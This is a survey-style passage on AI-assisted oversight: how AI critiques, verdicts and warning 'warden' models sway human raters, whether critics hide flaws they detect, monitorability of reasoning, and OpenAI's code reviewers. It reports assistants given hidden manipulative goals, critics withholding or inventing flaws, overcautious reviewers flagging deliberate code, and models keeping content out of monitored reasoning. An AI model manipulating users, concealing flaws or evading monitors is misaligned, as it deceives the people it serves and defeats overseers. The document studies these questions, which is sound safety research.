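### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

How the help is presented also affects how people use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, measured the effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people to judge whether sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. The researchers had reliable labels for 1,918 sentences. They also built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

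The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of the human raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The next experiment tested which parts of the AI's output would help people with the difficult sentences. There were ten groups of about 72 people. Nine saw different combinations of these parts, and the tenth had no help. The table shows how often individual raters were right when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

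| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, each with evidence, reasoning and a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters evidence without reasoning or a verdict raised their overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement from any form of help. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly canceled out. Raters who saw arguments for both sides may have ignored both.

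A simple formula describes the tradeoff:

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the gain is how much its help raises people's accuracy in those cases, and the loss is how much it lowers their accuracy when it is wrong. The full explanation produced a gain of about 15 points. A loss of 22 points would cancel that gain if p were 60%, but if p were 90%, the loss would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

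Persuasive help therefore looks best when the AI is nearly always right. But then people could just accept its verdict, and human judgment adds little. People are most useful in the cases the AI gets wrong, which is where persuasion does harm. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can miss this harm.

In a further round, the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who had seen only the evidence, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it significantly worse. Help that corrects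 a beginner's mistakes may therefore distract the same person a few weeks later, which matters for companies such as OpenAI, whose contractors review answers for months.

### Criticism of sound answers

A critic asked to find flaws may also criticize a good answer, and the evaluator then sees only arguments against it. CriticGPT's main tests could not measure this harm because they used only buggy code, so a contractor who became more suspicious of everything would have looked more accurate.

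*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a related setting. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions while talking with an AI assistant: whom to hire, where to invest, which strategy to present to a company's board, and which files to let a coding assistant use. The assistant was honest in two of the four conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as steering the person toward a fund with high fees. In half of the conditions, a second, weaker model, called the warden, read the conversation and privately warned the person when it detected manipulation, but it could not block messages.

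Assistants with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it, even though the warden was a weaker model than the assistants it protected people from. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but for hiring it was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

The warnings also made people less willing to follow honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points on average. The warden often wrongly flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering in the hiring conversations, and sometimes wrongly flagged an honest interest in the best expected return as manipulation in the investment conversations. Not every change was harmful, since people who refused a coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to share specific files instead.

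Whether such warnings improve decisions overall depends on how common manipulation is. If m is the share of assistants with a hidden goal, and a bad decision costs the same in either case, the warden helps on balance when:

m × 35.0 > (1 − m) × 8.6

The warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when more than about 20% of assistants have a hidden goal. In the study, 50% did. If only one assistant in a hundred had a hidden goal, the warden would prevent about 0.35 bad decisions per 100 conversations and cause about 8.5. A warden could still be worthwhile if being manipulated did far more harm than ignoring good advice, or if it gave fewer false warnings.

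The same arithmetic applies to critiques when most of the answers are sound. The study also does not show how much people learned from the content of the warnings. Some of the protection may have come from general suspicion. Giving other participants warnings at random could have tested this.

### One critique shared by several judges

Labelers who read the same critique may also judge more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) contains a possible example, from a trial of a new way to review scientific papers. The trial used one paper that a machine learning conference had rejected after reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique without a rating, and four new reviewers used the critique to rate the paper. They could also consult the paper itself, and two did. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6.

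All four reviewers found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought the critique improved the quality of their work. The fourth, one of the two who consulted the paper, thought it made their work worse and worried that it might be biased. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle of the scale, because it determined which issues the reviewers considered.

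This trial tested whether the procedure could work. It used one paper, four people and no comparison group, so the narrower range could easily be a coincidence. But labelers who share a critique may all miss a flaw that it missed, and this matters for RLHF because a majority vote cannot correct an error that every labeler makes. A company could reduce this risk by giving each labeler a critique from a different model, or by giving some labelers no critique.

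### Checking the point that decides the verdict

Help improves a person's judgment when they can check the point the verdict depends on. The critique of Program A allows this because one file path shows whether the program is unsafe. Quoted evidence about a sentence can allow it too, even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This may be why Jain and colleagues' raters benefited from the quotations without being misled by the AI's mistakes.

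When people cannot check the point that decides whether an answer is right, they tend to judge the AI's help by how it sounds or by its smaller claims. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study could verify many details of a wrong explanation, and they grew more confident. In such cases the help changes what people believe, but it improves their accuracy only to the extent that the AI is right. A critique is safer than a general explanation if it names a specific failure and gives the reader a way to reproduce it, which a vague warning that code "may be insecure" does not do.

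Seeing arguments for both sides may help evaluators when they cannot check an answer directly, but the evidence is mixed. Such arguments made Recchia and colleagues' participants more accurate when the assistant was wrong, but made no difference to Jain and colleagues' raters. The natural equivalent for critiques would be a reply defending the answer, so that a labeler who sees an objection to a sound program also sees why the objection fails.

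Another common proposal is to ask people to judge before they see the help. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who showed that this can reduce over-reliance. It does not solve the problem alone, because participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded their own answers first and still moved toward wrong ones. Those participants mostly had to guess, however, so they had little reason to keep their first answers. A contractor who has already spent 50 minutes reviewing a program is better able to notice a false comment, and would also have written down any bugs they found that the critic missed.

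## Flaws a model can detect but does not explain

People checking a critique can check only what the critic wrote. Suppose a critic internally detects that Program A's path check is unsafe but writes only that the program cannot write to files. The labeler may dismiss that complaint and approve the program. For critiques to expose a model that hides flaws, the critic must therefore be able to describe those flaws and must actually do so.

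In a passage they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues explain how training could go wrong. Suppose a generator can write a good answer and a worse one, but the critic cannot explain what makes the second one worse. The labeler then has no reason to mark it down, so training does not discourage it. Over time the generator would move toward answers whose flaws the critic cannot explain. To prevent this, the critic has to be at least as good at explaining flaws as the generator is at avoiding them. A more ambitious goal is a critic that can explain every flaw it can detect.

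### Comparing verdicts with critiques

To see how far their models were from that goal, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model:

- **Generating (G):** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discriminating (D):** the quality of the answer that the model chooses from N of its own, by picking the one it considers least likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing (C):** the quality of the answer that critiques select from N. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe flaw wins. An invalid critique counts as no flaw.

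If D is higher than C, the model's yes-or-no verdicts contain information that its critiques leave out. Suppose the model gives Program A an 80% chance of being flawed and Program B a 30% chance. As a discriminator, it correctly chooses B. But if its critique of A mentions only an unclear variable name, while its critique of B points out a missing error message, a person relying on the critiques will choose A.

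The researchers mostly used N = 2. The model writes two answers, one is selected using the discriminator or the critiques, and labelers compare it with a random choice from the same two. Half the time the random choice is the selected answer, which counts as half a win. Even perfect selection therefore wins 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time, and random selection wins 50%. For larger N, the maximum win rate is 1 − 1/(2N).

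If a chooser picks the better answer with probability q, its win rate is 25% + q/2. A chooser with a 60% win rate therefore picks the better answer 70% of the time, and one with a 55% win rate picks it 60% of the time. A difference in win rate reflects a difference twice as large in how often the chooser is right.

The model chooses between answers to the same question, so recognizing that a question is hard doesn't help it. With the simpler measure of counting correct verdicts, a model could get many right just by recognizing hard questions, because most answers to them are flawed.

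### Results on summaries and artificial tasks

Both methods of choosing generally beat picking an answer at random, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, choosing with the discriminator worked better than choosing with critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they were also better at telling good summaries from bad ones, so the discriminator's lead stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest.

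On the artificial tasks, the discriminator did better than the critiques on logical formulas but worse on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text. As models grew, the discriminator may have got worse relative to the critiques on most of these tasks, but it improved relative to them on the multiple-choice questions.

Critiques can outperform the discriminator because they get an outside check that it does not. On addition, for example, the critic can guess that a certain digit is wrong, and a program then confirms or rejects the guess. Saunders and colleagues suspected that critiques would do worse than the discriminator on these tasks without the check, but did not test this. They also considered the check a real advantage of involving a person. On summaries, critiques did worse than the discriminator even with this advantage. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary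 instead of one improved the person's choices, but they still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

Training generators on the discriminator's verdicts, without critiques, could work where people can label flaws correctly. But on harder tasks, the discriminator would also learn to miss the flaws that labelers miss.

### Writing style and other hints

A discriminator can also do well without detecting any flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to have more flaws. Their generator had learned by imitating labelers, so its summaries could contain similar hints. In that case the critique leaves out no flaw that the model detected, because the model's judgment rests only on a statistical association. The artificial tasks contain no such hints.

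Another of their tests makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. The researchers had the largest model pick the honest summary from pairs containing one honest and one misleading summary, first using its verdicts and then using its helpfulness rating for the best of several critiques. The second method improved with more critiques but leveled off below the first. The same labeler wrote both summaries in a pair, so the model could not identify the honest one from the labeler's usual style, though a deliberate lie may leave other traces. The critique method was also at a disadvantage because no person checked the critiques, and the model may have rated nitpicks above serious flaws.

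Some judgments may resist explanation however well a critic is trained. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.) describes a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. Its prediction may rest on thousands of small patterns it cannot list, and a less likely word may be easier to defend. Training that rewards convincing arguments could then favor the less accurate answer.

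Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their research assumes models can put their reasons into words. They cite a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu on eliciting what a model knows, and say the cases where this assumption fails may be a core difficulty of alignment.

### The 2024 test with inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, the CriticGPT team, returned to the question with code, training discriminators to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. They trained the discriminators on pairs of good and bad programs, and added good and bad code from many other sources to make them as accurate as possible. Larger models did better.

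In general, the discriminator's scores did not predict the critics' success especially well. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If discriminators show what a model can detect, critics should do worst in these cases.

This result does not show that the critics explained everything the models could detect. The following invented counts for 1,000 buggy programs show why.

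| | Discriminator detects the bug | Discriminator misses the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Critic names the bug | 600 | 150 |
| Critic does not name the bug | 100 | 150 |

The 100 programs in the lower left contain bugs that the model can detect but does not explain. The 54% figure describes programs like those in the right-hand column, and in this example the critic catches half of them. That share would be the same if the lower left held 10 or 300 programs instead of 100. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often critics failed on bugs that the discriminator had confidently detected.

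The team left the question open because the discriminator was a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The critics identified many bugs that the discriminator missed, so the team could not use its verdicts to judge what the critics left out. They tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to bring out the model's knowledge.

There are several possible reasons. A critic can list a problem it is unsure about, while a discriminator has to sum up the whole program in one number. Writing a critique may also help a model work out whether something is wrong, as Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2022. The two studies are also hard to compare because the earlier one trained a single model for both jobs and had it choose between answers.

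### Tests against errors that experts marked

The *FindTheFlaws* collection can be used to check whether a critic names the right error. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Recchia and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. One of the five, a Claude model, then compared the explanations with the experts' notes.

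A model that accurately judges whether a solution is correct may still fail to identify the error accurately. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was much worse than the other two at naming the error. On Lojban, all five models tested gave similarly accurate verdicts, but o3-mini was clearly better than most of the others at naming the errors. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

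Grading can account for part of such a difference. Recchia and colleagues also gave the tasks to human experts, whose results allow the same comparison.

| Flawed material | Experts judged it flawed | Experts' explanation matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Sentences about law | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about surgery | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 86.7% | 86.7% |

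The programming and law experts often rejected a flawed item but gave a different reason from the one in the reference explanation. Some may have been right by luck, and others may have described a real problem in another way. But grading alone probably does not explain GPT-4o's weakness, because o3-mini, also from OpenAI, had the same grader and reference explanations.

A critic may name the wrong error because it failed to find the right one. When a model compared each flawed solution with a correct one and described the first error, its description matched the reference for 73.8% of the science questions and 92.6% of the mathematical problems. Models that saw only the flawed solution missed some errors that a model could find and describe with the correct solution beside it, so the difficulty with those errors was in finding them.

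People may not notice when a critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. One set contained 314 arguments with the right verdict on whether a program worked but a faulty explanation. Human programmers' accounts of the flaws in these arguments matched the reference only 26.4% of the time, though some of the disagreement may reflect ambiguous cases. If a critic correctly says a program is broken but invents the bug, the label on the program may still be right, but a contractor who rates that critique highly teaches the critic to give false explanations.

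### Errors corrected without comment

Researchers can also look for unspoken knowledge in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that inserted errors into these steps. The models could recover and give the right final answer without mentioning the error. The researchers could also distinguish the runs with errors from the correct ones by the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally. A tool that reads activations could use that information without the model having to put it into words, as a critique would require.

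The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When an 8-billion-parameter model made a reasoning error on grade-school mathematics problems, it still gave the right answer only 1.9% of the time, and the rate was below 1% in every other case tested. The models may have failed to detect these errors, or detected them and carried on anyway; the recovery rates are consistent with both. Either way, tests with inserted errors can overstate how well a model will catch its own. OpenAI's later code reviewer has the same problem when it checks code from its own model.

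### Unable or unwilling

A language model can be called unwilling, rather than unable, to explain a flaw if better instructions or incentives would get it to produce the explanation. If every attempt fails, the model is probably unable to explain the flaw, although nobody can try every instruction.

The 2022 comparison comes closer to testing whether a model is unable to explain the flaws it detects, because nothing in the model's training rewarded it for hiding them. But imitation training may be a poor way to draw out what a model can explain, and Saunders and colleagues write only that their models "cannot or do not" articulate some of their knowledge. Recchia and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between verdicts and explanations to a model's "ability (or predilection)".

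Changing the instructions gives some evidence about the second possibility. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one physically impossible in each pair. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". The instructions did not warn them about flaws. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies.

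The researchers then retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, so at least some of the earlier failures depended on the prompt. But three of the four also solved fewer of the valid problems, so asking for defects may have made the models too ready to suspect them.

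One way to catch a critic that withholds a flaw from its final critique is to read its written reasoning, where the flaw may still appear. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

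*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives figures from the tests. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

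These two abilities appear to have different causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

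Neither ability shows that a model cannot explain a flaw. A student who solves a problem mentally can often explain the solution afterward, and these tests did not involve writing critiques. The tests do show that a critic could detect a subtle flaw without leaving any written sign of it, and the critique would then be the only text where the flaw could appear.

None of these experiments gave a critic an incentive to hide flaws from the person it was helping. A direct test could train a generator to plant flaws known to the experimenters, use the same model as the critic, and see whether rewarding accurate critiques made it report them. The critic might share the generator's tendency to conceal flaws, and training with inserted bugs might not remove that tendency, because the critic could earn its reward by reporting the kinds of bug that contractors insert without reporting other kinds.

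## After CriticGPT: data labeling and code review

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help people label training data, but the later critics that companies have documented are mostly for software engineering. They comment on proposed code changes for the engineers who have to maintain the code. Far less is public about whether labelers ever used such critics in their regular work.

### The record on labeling

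When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it wrote that it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labeling and planned to scale the work up and put it into practice. In December 2025, Maja Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, wrote with colleagues that the model had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The remark appears in a passage about reviewing changes to whole software projects, so it may mean only that CriticGPT could not do that job. It leaves open whether labelers used a similar critic on shorter answers.

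In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Critics could nonetheless be in daily use without any public record, since a company gains little by describing its labeling tools to competitors. The public evidence that critics improve labels still comes from experiments.

The group behind CriticGPT broke up around the time of its release. McAleese and colleagues credited the work to the scalable oversight team within Superalignment, a project that OpenAI had started in July 2023 to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and Popular Science reported the end of the team in *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. That August, Fortune (2024) listed Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who co-wrote the 2022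 summary study, among the researchers who had since left. Several people who had argued for giving labelers critics were no longer at OpenAI to carry out the plan, though this doesn't show that the company dropped it. Trębacz stayed and later worked on the code reviewer.

Rules for contractors offer a partial view of more recent practice. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Some contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's responses, and others review that work. One document bars these reviewers from using AI to review, write feedback or translate. Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and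 that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

Such a ban doesn't rule out an official critic. When contractors secretly ask a chatbot for answers, the company cannot tell which labels the chatbot affected. If OpenAI supplied the critiques, it would know what each labeler had seen and could measure how often false comments misled them. Still, the second reviewers are told to work without AI, even though their task is nearly the same as that of the contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers with CriticGPT in 2024. This is modest evidence against assisted labeling in the work that document covers.

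Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. A critique cannot help a labeler who is not trying, but a critic that flags suspicious labels might help the company find such labelers.

Some companies may skip assisted labeling and automate the judgment instead. In September 2025, Slashdot relayed a WIRED report that the contracting firm GlobalLogic seemed to be using its human raters to train a Google system meant to replace them by rating responses automatically.

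### The missing test of trained models

Even if labelers did use critics, it would remain unclear how much the resulting models improved. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would be to train one generator on labels from contractors with a critic and another on labels from contractors without one, then compare their code. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, their data will train a better model. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison since.

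The experiment would be expensive. At the contractors' median pace of about 50 minutes per critique, 10,000 reviews would take more than 8,000 hours. The experiment needs two such sets, plus the computation to train a reward model and a generator on each.

The assumption is plausible, but testing the critic alone, by counting the bugs it catches at the start, cannot confirm it, because training changes the answers that the critic has to judge. Suppose a critic always catches the unsafe path check in the "/safedir" program but always misses a subtler hole, which lets an attacker swap the file for a link to another directory after the program checks the path and before it opens the file. Assisted labelers would penalize the first flaw but miss the second. The generator would learn to compare whole directory names, which is an improvement, but it would not learn to close the second hole. Training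 could even make that hole more common if code containing it happened to look cleaner.

A smaller version of the experiment could use programming tasks with thorough hidden tests to check for this problem and for consistent errors that the critic adds to the labels. Labelers would choose between programs without seeing the tests. Researchers would then use the tests to score the generators trained on those choices, so the result would not depend on the human judgment under study.

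The team also did not determine whether critiques can work in recursive reward modeling at all, or when it would become worthwhile to add a second level of helpers, such as a model that helps people judge critiques.

### A reviewer with access to the whole project

In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described the automatic code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers usually submit their work as a pull request, which colleagues examine before it enters the shared code. Most earlier automatic reviewers received only the changed lines, called the diff, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. The Codex reviewer can open any file in the project and run code.

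*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) uses an example to show why the rest of the project matters. A program sends a notification called "rawResponseItem/completed". Someone tidying up the code changes the last word to "done". Only one line changes, and the program still compiles. But another OpenAI service, Codex Cloud, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. Even a skilled reviewer could not know this from the diff alone.

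Trębacz and colleagues had people evaluate comments that several reviewers made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the project and the ability to run code, it caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved the results further, and the trained model, GPT-5-Codex, made fewer wrong or unimportant comments.

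CriticGPT had to describe a bug without testing whether it was real. A reviewer that can run code can test for a bug before reporting it. In the "/safedir" case, such a reviewer could create a neighboring directory, request a file from it, and comment only if the program opened the file.

The project files also lack some information, so the reviewer often cannot tell what the developer intended, and it may not have the full environment in which the program will run. OpenAI lets teams supply some of what is missing by writing their own review rules in a file called AGENTS.md. The Codex team has a rule about notifications like the one in Srikanth's example. In OpenAI's main test, reviewers with written rules reported 98% of the problems that the rules were meant to catch, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. Broad rules easily produced unnecessary comments, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow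 ones that also explain the safe alternative.

These rules spare experienced engineers from repeating warnings about known dangers, but they do not help the reviewer find a kind of flaw that nobody on the team has thought of.

### When a comment is worth making

Engineers can ignore a reviewer, so OpenAI tried to make its comments worth reading. Its formula for the value of a comment sets the expected saving against the costs of checking and of false alarms. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The value of showing a comment then depends on the chance that it is correct:

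- at 80%: 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +40 minutes
- at 20%: 0.2 × 60 − 5 − 0.8 × 15 = −5 minutes

The break-even point is about 27%. Even a comment that is certainly correct can waste time. If fixing a typo in a private research notebook saves one minute but reading and checking the comment takes five, the net loss is four minutes.

The result depends heavily on how long checking takes, which can be much longer than 5 minutes. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled thinking at first that some comments on old code were wrong, and realizing only after an hour of close study that Codex was right. With an hour of checking, a comment that is 80% likely to be correct has a value of 0.8 × 60 − 60 − 0.2 × 15 = −15 minutes. Checking for that long is worthwhile only if the bug is serious. If catching it saves ten hours, the value rises to about seven hours.

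Trębacz's experience is also relevant to the claim that critiques are easier to check than answers. The very experienced software engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they had not written and did not maintain. Many labelers are in the same position, because they are seeing a program for the first time and lack its author's knowledge of what it is supposed to do.

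Teams can adjust how much the reviewer reports by changing its written instructions. GPT-5 produced a long list of problems when told to report everything it could find, and a shorter, more accurate one when told to report only serious bugs that the developer would surely fix. CriticGPT's search procedure controlled the same tradeoff between precision and recall.

### What authors do with the comments

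By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments, often with help from Codex. Trębacz and colleagues also reported that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, and credited the reviewer with preventing several critical failures. Srikanth's 2026 update does not include newer rates.

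The 52.7% figure shows that engineers found many comments worth acting on, which a laboratory test could not have shown. But it doesn't measure precision, because an author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment about a problem too small to fix. It doesn't measure recall either, because it leaves out bugs the reviewer missed. The drop in later bug fixes is closer to what matters, but OpenAI's coding models were improving during the same period, and the report mentions no comparison group that worked without the reviewer.

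Two independent studies of open-source projects on GitHub show how much results depend on the measure used. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and counted a comment as resolved if someone had closed its discussion thread. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations and checked whether a related change reached the final version of the code. They separately tracked whether code authors adopted the exact replacement code that reviewers often propose.

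| Source | Comments counted | Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex comments inside OpenAI | Author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex comments on GitHub | Thread marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | AI comments on human-written code | Related change followed without further discussion | 24.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Human comments on human-written code | Related change followed without further discussion | 47.6% |
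| Zhong and colleagues | Replacement code proposed by AI | Adopted in the final version | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Replacement code proposed by people | Adopted in the final version | 56.5% |

The low rates for AI in Zhong and colleagues' study are compatible with OpenAI's figure. Their study covered many tools, and Codex was not among the seven with enough data for a separate analysis. They also ignored changes that authors later reversed and changes in rejected pull requests.

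The gap between human and AI reviewers in the same study is harder to dismiss. It extended beyond matters of taste to defects, where authors adopted 53.7% of the fixes that people proposed but only 16.7% of those that AI proposed. Part of the reason may be social, since a colleague can refuse to approve a change until the author responds, while ignoring a bot usually has no consequences. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started got no reply.

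Human reviewers also asked clarifying questions, which AI reviewers rarely did. More than 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements, while 31% of human comments on human-written code asked what the author was doing and why. These questions can expose misunderstandings that aren't visible in any single line of the program.

To learn why some threads stayed open, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an unresolved comment. In 112 cases the developer explained that the code was deliberate. One reviewer had objected that an alert took too long to disappear, but the delay was intended. In 67 cases the comment was wrong, and in four of these the reviewer had invented something about the code. But in 114 cases the developer had accepted the comment and never closed the thread, so an open thread is poor evidence that a comment was mistaken.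 Most unresolved comments had no reply, so we don't know why they stayed open.

The same caution applies to comparisons between products. Developers resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments and 54.8% of Codex's. But nearly 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, while Copilot's were spread across defects, documentation, layout and alternative approaches. Rewording documentation takes far less work than repairing faulty logic, so the higher rate does not show that Copilot was the better reviewer.

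Cynthia and colleagues found that including replacement code was the strongest predictor of whether developers would resolve a review comment, and that long, complex comments were less likely to be resolved. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of more than 22,000 AI comments that also linked concrete code suggestions to later changes. Replacement code makes a comment easier to apply, but not necessarily easier to verify. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions made the code longer and more complex than adopted human suggestions did.

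Anthropic reports that engineers agree with its own code reviewer much more often. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The average review takes about 20 minutes. Among pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 problems. Engineers marked less than 1% of all findings as incorrect. The reviewer's precision is probably lower than that figure suggests, because engineers may ignore doubtful comments without marking them or trust the reviewer without checking.

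Trębacz said that engineers' responses to comments in deployment also offer training signals for recursive reward modeling. That would apply the 2018 proposal to everyday work, where the judges would be better informed than labelers because they know their own code. But such data would reward comments that people accept. It would have counted against the correct comments that Trębacz first took for mistakes, unless someone spent the hour needed to confirm that they were right. Trębacz acknowledged the risk of favoring what is easy to measure over what would matter in the worst case.

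### Why the reviewer and the training checker differ

OpenAI also uses automatic checks to grade code while it trains its models. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the reviewer for this because, although both jobs consist of finding mistakes in code, they involve different tradeoffs and information.

False alarms waste an engineer's time and attention, but no engineer reads the checker's objections during training. Suppose that checking an objection takes no time, a false alarm does only as much harm as two wasted minutes, and a correct objection still saves 60 minutes. An objection is then worth raising when its chance of being correct exceeds 2 / (60 + 2), or about 3%, compared with 27% when an engineer reads it. A training-time checker should therefore raise many objections that a code reviewer should leave out.

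The checker also has more information than a reviewer about what the code is supposed to do. A training task can come with precise instructions and extra information that the generator does not see, and the checker can penalize any departure from these. A reviewer works on real projects with incomplete specifications and local conventions. If it treats its guess about the developer's intention as a requirement, it will flag deliberate choices as problems, as the AI reviewers in Cynthia and colleagues' study often did.

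Using one model for both jobs could make each worse. A generator trained against an oversensitive reviewer may learn to satisfy it with overly cautious or stylized code that annoys its users. For example, if the reviewer flagged every file operation without elaborate error handling, the generator would learn to add error handling everywhere, including places where it hides real failures.

An oversensitive checker is tolerable in training only if its false alarms are mostly random. If it always flags the same harmless style, the generator learns to avoid that style. So even developers who prefer high recall need to find out which kinds of correct code the checker rejects.

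### One model as both writer and reviewer

Although OpenAI treats reviewing as a separate training task, the same Codex model writes and reviews code. Like Saunders and colleagues' self-critiquing model, it should improve at both tasks together. But it may also miss its own characteristic mistakes, or learn to write flawed code that its reviews do not catch.

The available evidence compares the reviewer's comments on Codex-written and human-written code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, but acknowledged that the two sets of code differ.

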